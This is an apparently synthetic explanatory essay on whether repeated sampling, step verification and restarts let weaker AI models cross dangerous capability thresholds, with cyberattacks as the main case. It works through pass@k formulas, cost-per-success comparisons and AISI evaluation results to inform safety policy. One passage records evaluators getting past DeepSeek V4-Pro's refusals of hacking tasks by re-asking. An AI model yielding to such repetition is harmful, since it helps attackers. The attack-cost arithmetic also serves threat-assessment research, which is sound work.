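# Whether repeated sampling lets weak models cross dangerous capability thresholds

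## The question and the terms it needs

Repeated sampling means running the same AI model on the same task many times and keeping any run that succeeds. This is a problem for safety rules when the task is dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, because a model that nearly always fails may still succeed for someone who can afford thousands of runs. Two bloggers took opposite sides on this in April 2026, just after the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from the public. Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that security had become a spending contest, in which defenders must spend more on AI searching than attackers do. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, replied that extra runs of a weak model soon stop turning up anything new, so the side with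 the better model wins.

Their disagreement matters for how companies and governments regulate AI. Many rules depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies and counts such thresholds among the elements the policies share. Some laws instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a model tests below a capability threshold, can it still do what a model at the threshold can do by making more attempts, and at what cost?

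### Attempts, budgets and verifiers

An attempt, or run, is one independent try at a task, from a fresh start to success, failure or a preset cutoff. It can be one short answer or hours of work in which the model opens files, types commands and responds to the results. In *Large Language Monkeys*, a large study of repeated sampling, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model fix bugs in real software and counted each session, with all its steps, as one attempt.

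The single-attempt success rate, p, is the chance that a given model succeeds at a given task in one attempt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex, includes three short programming problems on which the model's rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A "weaker" model here is one with a lower p on the task in question, so a model can be the weaker of two on one task and the stronger on another. Frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given date.

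Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of roughly a short word each, and a token budget limits how many a model may use in one attempt or in total. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts all the tokens the model reads, writes and reasons through. In the test that prompted Breunig's post, AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at taking over a simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

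A verifier is anything that distinguishes correct results from incorrect ones, such as a test suite for a program, a proof checker for a theorem, or a crash for someone looking for bugs. In "capture the flag" hacking exercises, the designers hide a secret string in the target system, and producing the string proves that the break-in succeeded.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working program that uses it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* compares the exploit to a lockpick made to fit a lock's design flaw. Noticing a vulnerability is often much less work than writing an exploit, but people sometimes conflate the two when they make claims about what weak models can do.

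An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A company that serves a model over the internet can notice a customer making thousands of suspicious attempts and cut off the account, but nobody can do this when an attacker runs a copy on their own machines.

### Why two runs of the same model differ

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and randomly draws the next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual rule that each token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. A single different token early on can lead the model to open another file first or try another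 idea, and everything after that differs too.

Repeated sampling depends on this variety. Chen and colleagues found that for one mid-sized version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 when the model had a single try and 0.8 when it had a hundred. More randomness makes the typical attempt worse, but only one of the hundred has to work.

Identical questions often get different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to varying server load. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a different result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as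 0.1. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tiny rounding differences in the first tokens can grow into quite different chains of thought in models that reason at length.

### The formula for k attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

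1 − (1 − p)^k

Take p = 0.01. A hundred attempts do not make success certain; they give a 63% chance. It takes 299 attempts to reach 95%.

Researchers usually report the average of this quantity over a set of tasks, called pass@k. They don't know the true p for each task, so they have to estimate. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives answers that are too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. Chen and colleagues avoid this bias by making n attempts, where n ≥ k, and counting the c correct ones. They then compute the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A related term, coverage, means the share of tasks on which at least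 one attempt succeeded, whether or not anyone can tell which attempt it was.

### Four conditions

The formula describes a real danger only if each attempt has some chance of success, the attempts are independent enough, someone can recognise a success, and attempts are cheap and can be repeated without penalty.

Breunig and antirez differ mostly over whether p is above zero. antirez cites an old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that appears only when one puts several separate facts about the code together. He holds that a weak model would never do that, however many tokens it had. The formal reply is that the temperature rule gives every token some probability. Brown and colleagues note that a model with a non-zero chance of producing every possible text would solve every problem given unlimited samples, but random typing would too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes common settings,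 such as top-k and nucleus sampling, that discard unlikely tokens before the draw, so the guarantee can also fail outright. Even a non-zero p may be too small to matter in practice. When Brown and colleagues gave eight Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of competitive programming tasks, none solved any of them. That result cannot distinguish a p of zero from a p of one in a million, but the two are much the same to an attacker with an ordinary budget.

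*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists independence as an assumption behind pass@k, meaning that each sample must be a separate draw from the model's output distribution. A model that makes the same mistake in nearly every run can still meet this assumption, but it has a low p. Attempts are not independent when they share something that affects their success, such as a set of hints that an attacker writes once and reuses every time. Suppose half of all such sets give p = 0 and the other half give p = 0.02. The average p is 0.01, as in the example above, but the chance of success never rises past 50%, because in half the cases every attempt fails.

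Someone then has to pick out the successful attempt. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish verifiers that never accept a wrong answer, such as proof checkers, from imperfect ones, such as software tests, which let some wrong programs through. With an imperfect verifier, there is a limit to how much more attempts can help. If 1% of attempts are right and another 1% are wrong but pass the tests, the first result to pass is right half the time, and more attempts only make it more likely that something passes. On two sets of programming problems, Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more of these false passes. Some of the models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model of the time, even with an infinite budget. How much this matters for hacking depends on the stage. An attacker who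 gains control of a machine knows the exploit worked, but a report of a possible flaw still needs checking.

The cost of an attempt varies enormously. Breunig put each of the 100-million-token Mythos Preview attempts at $12,500. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports an average of around $10 per run on AISI's narrower hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At those prices, 299 attempts would cost about $3.7 million and $3,000 respectively. Detection can also limit repeated attempts. Searching a downloaded copy of a program for bugs alerts no one, but a failed break-in may set off an alarm and lead the defenders to change passwords or close the hole. The 3 successes in 10 came from AISI's simulated network, where there were no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered alerts.

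### More attempts, longer attempts and better tooling

People who say that "more compute" makes a model more dangerous may mean that it gets more independent attempts or longer ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* says that a longer attempt gives the model room to explore and fix its mistakes, while several shorter ones raise the odds that at least one works. Better tools and instructions for the model can also improve results, and they may need no extra compute.

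An illustration from AISI and Irregular shows the difference. They wrote that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% with a longer attempt of 50 million, and so cross a capability threshold. The same 50 million tokens would also allow 25 attempts of 2 million each. If 5% is the model's chance on one particular task, the formula gives those 25 attempts a 72% chance of at least one success, far above the 30% for the single long attempt. But if the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, the 25 attempts add nothing. A single average over many tasks doesn't show which case applies.

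McFadyen and colleagues measured the trade-off by comparing one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting raised average success from 0.417 to 0.606. On twelve problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, it raised average success only from 0.625 to 0.653, and three of the six models did worse with the short runs. Splitting helps only if each run still has enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks, though with six models that trend is only suggestive.

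The study also let models submit answers repeatedly within one run, in some cases telling them whether each answer was right. This differs slightly from repeated sampling because each attempt can draw on earlier ones.

Tooling includes the software that lets a model run commands or summarise its notes, and also any hints a person supplies. It can raise p itself. After Anthropic publicised the flaws Mythos Preview had found, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by the security company AISLE, reported that all eight other models tested, one of them very small, detected the best-known flaw. But the models had received detailed context, including which part of the code to look at. Such a result shows what help can do for a weak model, but gives little evidence of what the same model would find by searching a whole codebase a thousand times.

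Several kinds of evidence bear on repetition, and none settles the question alone. The number of attempts needed for a given chance of success can be calculated from p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but p itself has to be measured. Experiments in mathematics and programming can measure it with thousands of attempts per task and fairly reliable verifiers, though on harmless problems and often with models that are now old. Controlled hacking tests are closer to the dangerous uses, but they tend to use five or ten attempts per task, and five attempts at a task with p = 0.01 will all fail 95% of the time. Work on real software has the most realistic targets, but outsiders usually see the bugs a model found and not the failed runs or human help behind them. The texts of company policies and laws show whether a threshold depends on one attempt, on many, or on a quantity such as training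 compute that repetition leaves unchanged.

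## How many attempts make up for a weaker model on one task

Rearranging the formula for k attempts gives the number a model needs. To reach a success chance of s, a model whose single attempts succeed with chance p needs

k = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. The idea is older than language models. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, under the heading "Random Restart", applies it to randomized search in general and works out that a search with p = 0.1 needs 44 runs for a 99% chance of success. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so k comes to about 3/p for a 95% chance and 4.6/p for 99%. The 3 and the 4.6 don't depend on the model. For the same target, the weaker of two models therefore needs about p_strong/p_weak times as many attempts.

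If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, someone who stops at the first success makes 1/p attempts and pays c/p on average. *The Retry Tax* (2026) lists this measure as Cost-of-Pass. The weaker model is cheaper if its c/p is lower, so the stronger model's cost per attempt, divided by the weaker model's, has to exceed the same ratio for their success rates. The value of c has to be an average over all attempts, because failures can cost more than successes. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) studied 3,840 attempts by AI models at mathematical puzzles from a website where people solve them by programming. The median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one.

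### A worked example

In an invented example, a stronger model has p = 0.30 and a weaker one has p = 0.01. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a hacking run of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight figure is based on advertised prices, and real costs may vary.

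For a 95% chance of success, the stronger model needs 9 attempts, which cost $765, and the weaker one needs 299, which cost about $356. The weaker model is cheaper overall because it needs 33 times as many attempts, but each costs one seventy-first as much. Someone who stops at the first success would spend an average of $283 with the stronger model and $119 with the weaker one.

The result reverses if the weaker model's success rate per attempt, p, is a little lower. Below about 0.0047, or one in 215, the stronger model is the cheaper way to reach a 95% chance of success. (For the average cost up to the first success, the threshold is 0.0042.) At p = 0.001, the weaker model needs 2,995 attempts, which cost $3,564. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on whether p is one in a hundred or one in three hundred, and telling those apart takes hundreds of runs. It also depends heavily on the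 price per run. AISI estimated that a run of the same length would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, and at that price a model would need p above 0.16 to be cheaper than the stronger one.

Checking the results can cost more than producing them. If a person has to check the output of every attempt in the example, at $5 each, the average bill rises to $619 for the weaker model but only $300 for the stronger one. The stronger model is cheaper whenever a check costs more than $1.70. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI to check systems for flaws, includes checking in the cost of each attempt and adds a fixed preparation cost shared by all attempts. It also notes that a deadline limits the number of attempts. With enough machines, 299 ten-hour runs can finish in ten hours, but one after another they take four months.

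Cheap models sometimes cost more per success than stronger ones. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports tests of eighteen models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 4.66% of its attempts and cost $1.365 per success, against $0.127 for GPT-5.6-sol. At about 6 cents per attempt, Mistral would have had to succeed about half the time to match GPT-5.6-sol's cost per success. These figures are averages over many tasks, so Mistral could still be cheaper on a particular one.

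### Chains of steps

A break-in usually takes many steps; AISI's simulated company network has 32. Suppose a task has n steps, each succeeds with chance q, a single failure ruins the run, and nobody finds out until the end. Then

p = q^n

On a 30-step task, a model that succeeds at each step with probability q = 0.9 completes the whole task with probability p of about 0.042, so 70 attempts are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. A weaker model with q = 0.5 has a p of about one in a billion and needs 3.2 billion attempts for the same chance. The stronger model is less than twice as likely to succeed at each step but 46 million times as likely to complete the task in one attempt. At the prices above, reaching the 95% chance costs about $6,000 with the stronger model and $3.8 billion with the weaker one.

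A low price makes up for very little of this. Over 30 steps, a model that costs 1/71 as much per run breaks even with the q = 0.9 model only if its q is at least 0.78. Over 100 steps, it needs 0.86. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, by the same arithmetic, small improvements in q greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the number of steps that a model has about even odds of completing without an error from 69 to 693.

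Now suppose someone can check each step as it finishes and retry only that step if it failed. A step that succeeds with probability q takes 1/q tries on average, so a task of n steps takes n/q tries, which is 33 for the better model and 60 for the weaker one. The weaker model needs 1.8 times as many tries, so it is cheaper overall if the better model costs more than 1.8 times as much per try.

Many tasks fall in between, with a check every few steps. If a failure means repeating a whole block of m steps, the expected number of steps is n/q^m. The table gives the totals for a 30-step task, assuming that nobody notices a failure until the run or block ends.

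| When errors come to light | Steps run at q = 0.9 | Steps run at q = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 33 | 60 | 1.8 |
| After every five steps | 51 | 960 | 19 |
| Only at the end | 708 | 32 billion | 46 million |

To retry a step, an attacker must also be able to restore the state before it. An attacker who is testing an exploit on their own copy of a program can restore that copy in seconds. On someone else's network, a failed step may crash the service, and the attacker may have no way to restore it.

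### Ord's half-life model

The formula p = q^n assumes that every step is equally risky and that a model never recovers from a mistake. Real agents, meaning models that work through a task by using tools, may do better or worse than that. The best-known data come from METR, which timed people on software tasks and measured how often AI agents completed the same tasks. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a very simple rule fits these results: an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work that the task would take a human. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

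p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord's explanation is that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any of them sinks the whole attempt.

Under the model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise.

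If the rule held for individual tasks, the number of extra attempts a weaker model needs would grow very quickly with task length. For a 95% chance of at least one success on a two-hour task, an agent with a half-life of one hour would need 11 attempts, and an agent with a half-life of two hours would need 5. On an eight-hour task they would need 766 and 47, and on a sixteen-hour task about 196,000 and 766.

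Later analyses differ on whether the failure rate is constant. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and lower values mean a falling one. Leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans about 0.37. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that his constant rate was probably wrong. With a value of 0.6 and a half-life of one hour, an agent would succeed at an eight-hour task about 9% of the time, and 32 attempts would be enough instead of the 766 needed at a constant rate.

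However, the curve may mislead, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. If the failure rate is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others, the longest tasks that an agent completes will mostly be easy ones, so the average failure rate will seem to fall with length. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the two explanations cannot be distinguished from a success curve like METR's, but that repeated runs of the same task can help. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the curve for "both runs succeed" should match the ordinary curve moved by exactly one doubling of task length. A falling failure rate gives a shift of at least one doubling, and a rising rate at most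 one.

Zhao found no model in METR's data with a shift clearly above one doubling. For all five frontier models in METR's first data release, the shift was clearly below one doubling, which suggests that failure became more likely as tasks went on. The result is less clear in the later release, where it disappeared for all ten frontier models when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had actually timed people. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short task that goes on for longer, and METR's data can't confirm that.

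Experiments that set the number of steps directly avoid some of these problems. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models chains of simple operations, such as updating account balances, and a task that involved following hidden links with a tool. A constant failure rate per step fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Within the longer runs, though, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. On the link-following task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links. At a constant failure rate, it would have succeeded 76% of the time with sixteen links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found a smaller shortfall across 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. A constant failure rate would give 33% on tasks about four times as long, but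 the model succeeded on 22.2%. One likely reason is that agents tend to keep building on a wrong assumption once they have made it.

The results on mathematics are closer to Ord's original model. Holmes and Schmitt tested whether success rates fall exponentially with problem length on Project Euler problems, measuring length by the times of the five fastest human solvers, and found moderate support. They add that such problems often depend on one good idea rather than a long chain of steps without errors.

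*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors at each step a "useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That seems right. The controlled experiments suggest that long unchecked tasks are even harder for weak models than the half-life model implies, but many of the models tested are old, and the tasks are artificial.

These curves can also be wrong for a single task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) measured how often METR's repeated runs of one agent on one task either all succeeded or all failed. If task length alone determined the chance of success, about 60% of these sets of runs should have been unanimous, but 83% were. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks may therefore solve some of them nearly always and others almost never. The attempt counts above apply only to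 a task on which the agent's per-attempt chance of success, p, matches the curve.

### A million steps with a small model

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that checking steps can make up for a weak model. Its system, MAKER, used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 (1,048,575) moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

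MAKER makes separate calls to the model for each move. Each call gives the position of the disks, the previous move and the strategy for solving the puzzle, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER collects replies until one answer leads every other by three votes. It discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, because these often come from faulty reasoning.

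Suppose the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, roughly the rate the paper reports for short replies. The chance of a million correct moves in a row is then around 10^−456, so restarting the whole puzzle would be hopeless. With voting, even if all the wrong replies agree, a wrong answer wins only about once in a billion moves, which lowers the chance of any error in the solution to about one in a thousand. The lead an answer needs to win grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per step.

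Meyerson and colleagues chose the model with the lowest price divided by success rate, as in the worked example. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors per step and gpt-4.1-nano was cheaper per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost of the company models they tested. Voting also depends on the model making errors on different moves each time. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini got no move wrong both times.

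A verifier that recognises a correct step makes retries worthwhile at any per-attempt success rate q above zero, even one in a hundred. Voting is weaker because it works only if the correct answer is more common than any wrong one. In the worst case, where all wrong attempts give the same answer, q must be above 0.5. Below that, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini, working one move at a time with voting, solved it in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side, which takes 143 moves. With 12 pieces a side, which takes 168 moves, it succeeded in only 16% of runs. It made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and always in much the same way. Asking the model to predict several moves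 ahead and comparing the overlapping predictions raised the success rate with 12 pieces to 56%. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so a mixture of weak models might get past moves that would stop each one alone.

MAKER's method therefore suits tasks with a known procedure, steps that the model usually gets right, and a current state short enough to pass on in full. Towers of Hanoi has all of these, and the researchers supplied the strategy. They distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and the million-step run tested only the ability to carry one out. In preliminary experiments, a version of MAKER that also worked out how to break up the task gave promising results on multiplying large numbers. Parts of a cyberattack resemble the tasks that suit MAKER. Trying a list of known flaws against a list of machines is a fixed procedure, and a successful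 login is easy to recognise. Discovering a new kind of flaw is different, because nobody can write down the steps in advance.

### When the chance is zero

If p = 0, ln(1 − p) is also zero and the formula has no answer, which means no number of attempts will help.

In practice, a true zero looks just like a very small chance. The Pythia models failed all 10,000 attempts at every programming problem, which is consistent with either. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves that for any fixed number of attempts, some non-zero chance is small enough to give practically the same results as zero. More failures lower the plausible upper limit on p, which a safety test can use, but they never show that p is exactly zero.

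In *Blind Spots* (2026), a small model called Tmax-9B made 32 attempts at each task in a set of command-line exercises. It solved 84% of the tasks at least once, while the larger GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% with a single attempt each. The other 16% may be beyond the small model. But if it had a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it would still fail all 32 attempts 72% of the time, and it would probably solve the task if given 299 attempts.

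Some zero scores come from how people run a model rather than from what it can do. Settings that discard unlikely tokens can remove an idea the task needs, but anyone running an open-weight model can switch them off. A refusal can also look like inability. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

Missing information is harder to fix. If a task requires a random 128-bit key that the model has never seen and cannot work out, each guess has about a 3 in 10^39 chance of being right, which is too low for any budget of attempts to overcome. Repeating the same prompt would not raise p, but a hint or a document containing the missing fact could raise it at once.

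The OpenBSD flaw that antirez cited lies between these cases. Suppose a model has to identify three separate facts in the same run to find it. If the model has a 20% chance of identifying each, p is 0.8% and 373 attempts give a 95% chance of success. If the chance for each is 1%, p is one in a million and the same target takes about 3 million attempts. His claim that a weak model would never find the flaw could therefore be true in practice even if p isn't zero. It could also be wrong for a model only moderately better at identifying each fact, and we can't tell which from his argument alone.

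A run can also be stopped too early. If the quickest successful run needs 5 million tokens and every run stops at 2 million, p is exactly zero for a model that could otherwise do the task, so a longer cutoff will help but more attempts won't.

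## When it pays to stop a run and start again

A cutoff that is too short rules out success, but one that is too long can waste most of the budget on runs that went wrong early and never recovered. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out the mathematics of choosing a cutoff for programs that search by making random choices.

A Las Vegas algorithm always returns a correct answer but takes an unpredictable time to find one. On the same problem, it might need a second on one run and a week on the next. Its run-time distribution, F, gives the chance F(t) that a run has finished by time t.

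### How the cutoff sets the cost

Suppose that runs are independent, that restarting costs nothing, and that we stop every run after t hours. Count time in whole hours. A run always uses its first hour, uses its second only if it has not finished after one, and in general uses hour k + 1 with probability 1 − F(k). Its average length L is therefore the sum of 1 − F(k) for k from 0 to t − 1. With probability 1 − F(t) the run fails and we are back where we started, so the expected total time E satisfies E = L + (1 − F(t))E. Solving for E gives

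E = [(1 − F(0)) + (1 − F(1)) + … + (1 − F(t − 1))] / F(t)

This is the same average cost per success, c/p, used to choose between cheap and expensive models, except that the cutoff now determines both c and p.

Three invented searches show how much the benefit of restarting depends on F. A "lucky or slow" search finishes in one hour with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes 100 hours. A memoryless search has a 10% chance of finishing in each hour, however long it has already run. A steady search takes 9, 10 or 11 hours with equal probability. The table gives the expected total hours for each.

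| Cutoff | Lucky or slow | Memoryless | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 10 | never succeeds |
| 5 hours | 46 | 10 | never succeeds |
| 10 hours | 91 | 10 | 14.5 |
| None | 90.1 | 10 | 10 |

Restarting every hour makes the lucky-or-slow search nine times faster. A 10-hour cutoff makes it slightly slower than no cutoff, because a run that has not finished after one hour cannot finish in the next nine. The memoryless search takes 10 hours on average with any cutoff. No run of the steady search finishes within 5 hours (F(5) = 0), so with a 5-hour cutoff it never succeeds, however many times we restart it. A 10-hour cutoff stops one steady run in three just before it would have finished.

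*Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a program finishes after one second 1% of the time and otherwise runs forever. Its expected running time is infinite, but restarting it every second reduces that to 100 seconds.

### Choosing a cutoff without knowing F

Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved the main results in 1993. If F is known, the best strategy is to always use the cutoff that minimizes E. Ashur and Har-Peled explain that a failed run provides no new information when F is already known and the next run is independent, so the cutoff that was best before the failure is still best after it.

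Usually nobody knows F, the distribution of the time a run takes to succeed. Luby and his colleagues proposed cutoffs for this case that follow the sequence 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where every two runs of one length lead to a run twice as long. The first fifteen runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets 8 units of time. The best length therefore gets about as much time as any other, and the number of lengths tried grows only with the logarithm of the total time. If the best fixed cutoff would take an expected time T, this sequence takes at most a constant times T log T. Without knowing something about F, no strategy can improve on that guarantee by more than a constant factor.

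Doubling the cutoff after each failure can be far worse than using the 1993 sequence. For the program that has a 1% chance of succeeding in its first second and otherwise never succeeds, each new run is twice as long as the last but only 1% less likely to be needed, so the expected time is infinite. Ashur and Har-Peled show that choosing each cutoff at random works about as well as the 1993 sequence if a cutoff of t units has probability 6/(π²t²). About 61% of runs then last one unit, 15% last two, and an occasional run is very long.

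The guarantee is loose. It ignores constant factors and assumes unlimited time, and the logarithmic factor can be large for someone with a fixed budget. The unit of time also matters, because a sequence whose first run lasts one second takes a long time to reach runs of a day.

### Many machines at once

An attacker with many machines can also run copies in parallel and stop when one succeeds. With ten machines and no cutoff, the lucky-or-slow search still takes 35.5 hours on average, because all ten runs are slow 35% of the time. If every machine restarts each hour, the average falls to about 1.5 hours. That uses about 15 machine-hours, compared with 10 for one machine with restarts, because the other machines keep running during the hour in which one succeeds. Running ten copies of the steady search saves at most about an hour.

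Luby and Ertel (1994), in *Optimal Parallelization of Las Vegas Algorithms*, extended the theory to parallel runs. According to Ashur and Har-Peled's summary, they found that the best strategy seems hard to compute, but a fixed cutoff is still optimal under certain assumptions. When F is unknown, running the 1993 sequence separately on each machine is optimal in theory.

*Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) tested these strategies on programs that plan a robot's path around obstacles. Restarts made planning at least three times faster in many cases where run times were unstable. They gave no advantage on a task with stable run times.

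### When run times vary enough

Physicists study the same problem, which they call stochastic resetting, in systems such as a particle that wanders at random until it hits a target. Shlomi Reuveni and Arnab Pal helped develop a simple test for whether restarting helps. Occasional restarts at random moments shorten the average time to finish if the standard deviation of run times is larger than their mean.

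*The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) derives the test by asking how much time is left in a run when a random restart interrupts it. A random moment is more likely to fall in a long run than a short one. If run times have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average time left is (μ² + σ²)/(2μ). A fresh run takes μ on average, so restarting saves time when σ is greater than μ. *Random resetting in search problems* (2023) notes that restarts are guaranteed to help if run times have an infinite standard deviation.

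The same search can pass or fail this test depending on where it begins. *First passage under stochastic resetting in an interval* (2018) considers a particle moving randomly between two walls until it touches one. Restarts speed up the search if the particle starts within about 28% of the width from either wall, because it usually reaches that wall quickly but occasionally wanders far off. They slow the search down if the particle starts nearer the middle.

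Restarting can help even when a search fails the test. The lucky-or-slow search fails it, with a mean of 90.1 hours and a standard deviation of only 29.7. Random restarts about once every 100 hours would raise its average to 132 hours, as the test predicts. But random restarts about once an hour would lower the average to 26 hours, and the fixed one-hour cutoff lowers it to 10. A person deciding whether to restart an AI agent therefore needs to know how many runs succeed early, which can't be worked out from the average and standard deviation alone.

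### Heavy tails in search programs

Some search programs have run times so uneven that the average doesn't converge, however many runs are included. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, believed they were the first to find this in pure computation. *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) is the fuller study. It used backtracking solvers, which build up a solution one choice at a time and undo recent choices when they reach a dead end. The solvers normally broke ties between equally good choices by a fixed rule, but the researchers changed them to break ties at random.

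Gomes and colleagues ran the solver 10,000 times on the same partly filled 11-by-11 grid, which it had to complete without repeating a symbol in any row or column. Half the runs finished after at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million.

In a heavy-tailed distribution of this kind, the chance that a run lasts longer than x falls like x^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 0.5, waiting 100 times longer reduces the share of unfinished runs only tenfold. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite, and if it is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. The researchers' estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.67. (Strictly, a solver like this must finish once it has tried every combination, but the number of combinations is so large that runs rarely get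 that far.)

They attribute this to a few choices that matter far more than the rest. In a scheduling problem, once the critical tasks have workable slots, the others are often easy to schedule. A solver that gets the critical choices right at the start finishes almost at once, but one that gets any of them wrong may spend an exponentially long time rearranging the unimportant choices that follow. Some of their results support this. Run times had a less heavy tail for a solver that could jump back several choices after a dead end than for one that could not. Problems with no solution had no heavy tails, as one would expect if the short runs come from lucky early choices.

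Restarting cuts short the runs that begin badly. The next table shows how the results changed as researchers varied the cutoff on a problem of routing packages by truck and plane.

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeed | Average backtracks to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

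At the best cutoff, more than 99% of runs failed. Allowing 8,000 times as many backtracks raised the success rate per run to 32%, but finding a solution then took about 165 times as much computation. A higher success rate per run therefore doesn't guarantee that the search will take less computation.

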